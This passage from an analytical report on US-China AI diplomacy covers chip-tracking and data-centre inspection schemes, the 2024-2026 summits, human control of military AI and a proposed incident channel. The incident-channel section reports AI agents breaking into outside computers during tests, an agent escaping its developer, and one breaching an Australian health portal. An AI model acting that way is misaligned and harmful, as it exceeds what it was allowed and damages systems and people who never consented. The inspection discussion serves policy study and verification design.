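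This would slow Gan's clock if it worked, because extra chips shorten the warning time. But it wouldn't stop a secret project before anyone noticed it, and a kill switch would give one country enormous power over a rival. India started looking for alternatives after losing access to two American models for less than three weeks. It is hard to imagine the US or Chinese armed forces depending on chips that the other country could turn off.

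### What could inspectors check?

Inspectors would mainly check compute, because it is easier to find than an idea or a computer file. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, points out that large-scale AI development is detectable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the number of calculations in a training run and track chips to enforce the limit.

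| What inspectors check | How | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count them, or have chips report their location | Chips that a country smuggled in or never declared |
| Data centres | Visit them, install cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic | Small sites, or banned training disguised as permitted work |
| Training runs | Compare declared work with a repeat of it on other chips | Anything on undeclared chips |
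| Research | Interview staff and require openness | Better algorithms that researchers keep to themselves |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that counting chips could begin immediately but requires access to the buildings that house them. Remote checks would need chips with special features, such as the ability to send a signed reply to a trusted server nearby. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the server's request must come from a chip within 300 kilometres of the server.

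Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are being used for. Under Plan A, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. A draft treaty article, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, lists cameras, power measurements and in-person inspectors among the possible monitoring methods. It would also let inspectors repeat declared work at their own facility to see whether they got the same result.

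Inspectors wouldn't have to repeat all of a data centre's declared work. If 1% of it were false, a random sample of 300 pieces would have a 95% chance of including at least one false piece (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This works only if the operator cannot predict which pieces inspectors will choose, and if repeating honestly declared work gives almost exactly the same results.

The greatest difficulty is proving that a country has no secret project, because inspecting the data centres it reveals can't rule out others. Kokotajlo argues that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

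That is a good argument while the open projects are advancing, but during a pause a secret project only has to pass a frontier that has stopped moving. The remaining 1% could also be substantial. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute implies a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents, so 1% would be 200,000. If a country managed to gather and connect that many, the chips could do about 500 times as much calculation in three months as India's EKA-1 needed for training. These chips are probably scattered among many owners, which would make this difficult, but countries also have a reason to hide more chips once they expect a treaty.

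As better algorithms made secret projects easier to hide, the limit on training would have to fall, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. Bans on dangerous research could help, but compliance would be much harder to check than the number of chips in a building.

### Inspections can give away secrets

Inspections that reassure a rival can also give it useful information. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare partly because the transparency needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security, as Gan notes. A list of every large data centre would help inspectors, but also anyone planning sabotage. Inspectors who examined training code closely enough to detect cheating might learn how to build a better model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists this conflict between transparency and security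 among the main challenges for AI agreements.

Gan's monitoring costs include only resources, not these secrets. Kokotajlo estimates that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion initially, plus 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. That is small compared with the capital spending of America's largest technology companies. Governments could probably afford the equipment, so having to reveal secrets looks like the larger drawback.

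Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favours open research because researchers everywhere could learn which developments are dangerous and stop pursuing them. But in Gan's model, a follower would need almost 15 months to catch up instead of 12 if spillovers were halved, so sharing more would presumably shorten that time and give the leader less warning.

Inspectors could reduce the conflict by using sealed equipment that reports only whether a training run was below the limit, without revealing the model or the code. Both countries would have to trust the equipment, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. They could design and test it together before a crisis, but only if they started well before either wanted to pause.

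## What have the United States and China agreed, and what have they refused?

The United States and China have agreed to keep talking about AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, their presidents also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. None of this limits how fast either country develops AI or lets either inspect the other's data centres. Donald Trump has rejected international regulation, and Beijing has rejected calls to slow down.

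| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Published text | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | Each government's own summary | That the meeting took place |
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's own summary | Almost nothing, because command systems are secret |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | A statement by China's foreign ministry | Whether they meet |
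| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Two separate texts with similar wording | Whether they meet, but not how they use the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions, by Bessent's account | None on this point | Nothing so far |

### Geneva and Peru

Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency channel for AI when they met American leaders near San Francisco in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times. They authorised the talks that began in Geneva the following year. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an academic concern and soon turned to US export controls.

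Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a technology as "a trap". He also thinks loss of control seemed abstract to them because China was focused on using AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in AGI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claimed. Better evidence might change the Chinese delegates' minds if they really didn't see the danger. But if they saw it and distrusted American motives, evidence alone would do little while Washington was tightening its chip controls.

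Biden and Xi still reached an understanding in Peru that November. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the White House's wording was narrower, committing the leaders to human control over the decision to use such weapons. The Chinese summary echoed this. An army could honour that commitment and still let software decide which radar signals look like incoming missiles. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false alarm would then make the decision without controlling the information behind it.

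Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, and that they didn't seem particularly interested.

### Why the talks resumed in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability alarmed both governments and changed the Trump administration's mind. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to the Chinese government website gov.cn. By July the two sides were planning a first session for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

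Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). The Los Angeles Times raised the concern that China would present itself as the weaker party to win concessions. Officials in Washington now believe China did this when it joined the World Trade Organization and in later negotiations on cybersecurity.

The first session took place as part of trade talks held from 20 to 23 September. According to the Chinese commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue because they already lead the trade negotiations. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior people and regular meetings. It also ties AI safety to negotiations over tariffs and chips, the subject that derailed the Geneva talks, so a trade dispute could interrupt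 both.

Both governments published their commitments after Xi's visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese "in November 2026". The American text refers to "super intelligence" throughout, while the Chinese text refers to AI.

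Trump claimed that Xi liked the new name. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The White House uses the name to mean AI in general, so the two commitments are equivalent, but neither text defines what counts as an incident.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The claim that the presidents agreed on military AI comes from Bessent. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, he told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes him as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would prevent a drone from choosing even a single target by itself, while the second would allow that unless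 the attack counted as major, and Bessent didn't say which attacks do.

The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That principle is broad enough to cover weapons, but it doesn't commit China's armed forces to anything specific. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

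The presidents had an obvious opportunity to put the military understanding in writing when, on the same day, they and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) has four points, and none mentions AI or repeats the commitment made in Peru. Russia's presence may have made AI harder to include, but the United States and China could have published a separate sentence on it.

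Even a written promise of human involvement could mean very little. If software proposes 120 targets an hour and an officer has to approve each one, he has 30 seconds per target and can do little except trust the machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless clear rules reserve certain decisions for humans. He also said that China's army wants AI partly to decide faster than its opponents, which gives it a reason to keep human checks short. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

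### What would an incident channel need?

An incident channel is meant to stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The need for one became clearer in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computers during tests. VOA asked several specialists how a channel between Washington and Beijing could work.

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise it might have nothing to pass on. If a company has a 70% chance of noticing that its agent has escaped, a 70% chance of then telling its government, and the government has a 70% chance of telling the other country, the warning gets through only 34% of the time. A legal duty that raised the company's chance of telling its government to 95% would increase this to 47%. China's generative AI rules wouldn't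 help much with a laboratory accident, since they cover only services offered to the public.

The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would catch more incidents early, whereas Chan's might bring a warning only after the damage. But Triolo's would also lead to more calls and require the governments to admit to many embarrassing incidents.

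Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks that both leaders should quickly hear about anything affecting nuclear command systems. The country affected may not know whether it is facing an accident or an attack. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and officials in Beijing think the two are equally likely. If Washington would call after 90% of accidents, but would also call after 40% of attacks and claim they were accidents, a call raises the probability of an accident from 50% to only 69% (0.45 ÷ 0.65). If it would make that false claim after just 10% of attacks, a call raises the probability to 90%.

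A call would be more believable if it came before the victim had noticed anything, since an attacker normally wants to stay hidden. Technical records would help too, but a rival could learn from them how the agent got out, and perhaps how to break in. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The governments could begin by sharing only what the victim needs to stop the agent, such as the addresses it is using, and withhold details of the model.

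He would also give the job to dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. That seems essential, because a treasury secretary and a vice-premier don't have time to compare server logs themselves.

### Neither side will slow down

The best-known proposal for slowing down is Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier". It followed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by AI company employees. The essay proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. A company can adopt the first measure alone, and Anthropic promised to do so, but cooperation between countries requires China to take part.

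The Chinese objection is that pacing would preserve an American lead. That depends on what the agreement limits. If the United States is six to nine months ahead and both countries agree to advance at half their present speed, the gap in capability would stay the same, but China would take 12 to 18 months to reach America's current level. An agreed ceiling on capability would let China close the gap, because American companies would stop when they reached it and Chinese companies could keep going until they caught up.

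American officials would presumably find a ceiling as hard to accept as Chinese officials find a speed limit. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chip controls make a bargain harder still, because if they remained in force during a slowdown, America's advantage in computing power could keep growing even while its models stopped improving. Three days before the summit, the United States had extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Offering to relax the controls as part of the deal would answer much of China's objection, but the United States would then be giving up its main way of slowing China without knowing whether China would keep its side.

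In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI. He called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that required care, according to Interfax-Ukraine. He can consistently agree with Xi that guardrails are good while refusing to let anyone else design or enforce them. His administration's position is not a national consensus. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called that month for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

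Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on for now. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to stop.

### China's alternative, and India's place

China supports international governance of AI, but of a kind that wouldn't slow it down. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others, an evident reference to American export controls. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. At the city's annual AI conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones.

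Beijing also wants the United Nations to have a central role. Guo called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Trump administration instead presents the dialogue as a way for two powers to manage particular dangers. Bessent has suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and how to keep terrorists and other groups from using AI to obtain cyber or biological weapons. The two governments could work on those problems without settling who should govern AI worldwide.

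India has no formal role in these talks. It isn't a member of APEC, the Pacific economic group whose summit brought Trump and Xi to Shenzhen, and the incident channel covers only the United States and China. If an American agent broke into an Indian hospital, the channel wouldn't require anyone to tell India. This is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health portals. India could seek a similar arrangement with the United States, or support a wider system through the UN, where it would have a vote. But it has joined an American-led coalition on AI supply chains and distrusts China, so it may be reluctant to back an organisation based in Shanghai.

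India belongs to the G20, whose leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Romanian outlet Realitatea reported in *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa* (2026) that new technologies are on the agenda and that Trump had not said who would represent China. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the rest of the agenda and regarded the summit largely as a setting for another meeting between Trump and Xi. If Xi attends, the two will also have to deal with the tariff cuts and trade truce they left unsettled in Shenzhen.
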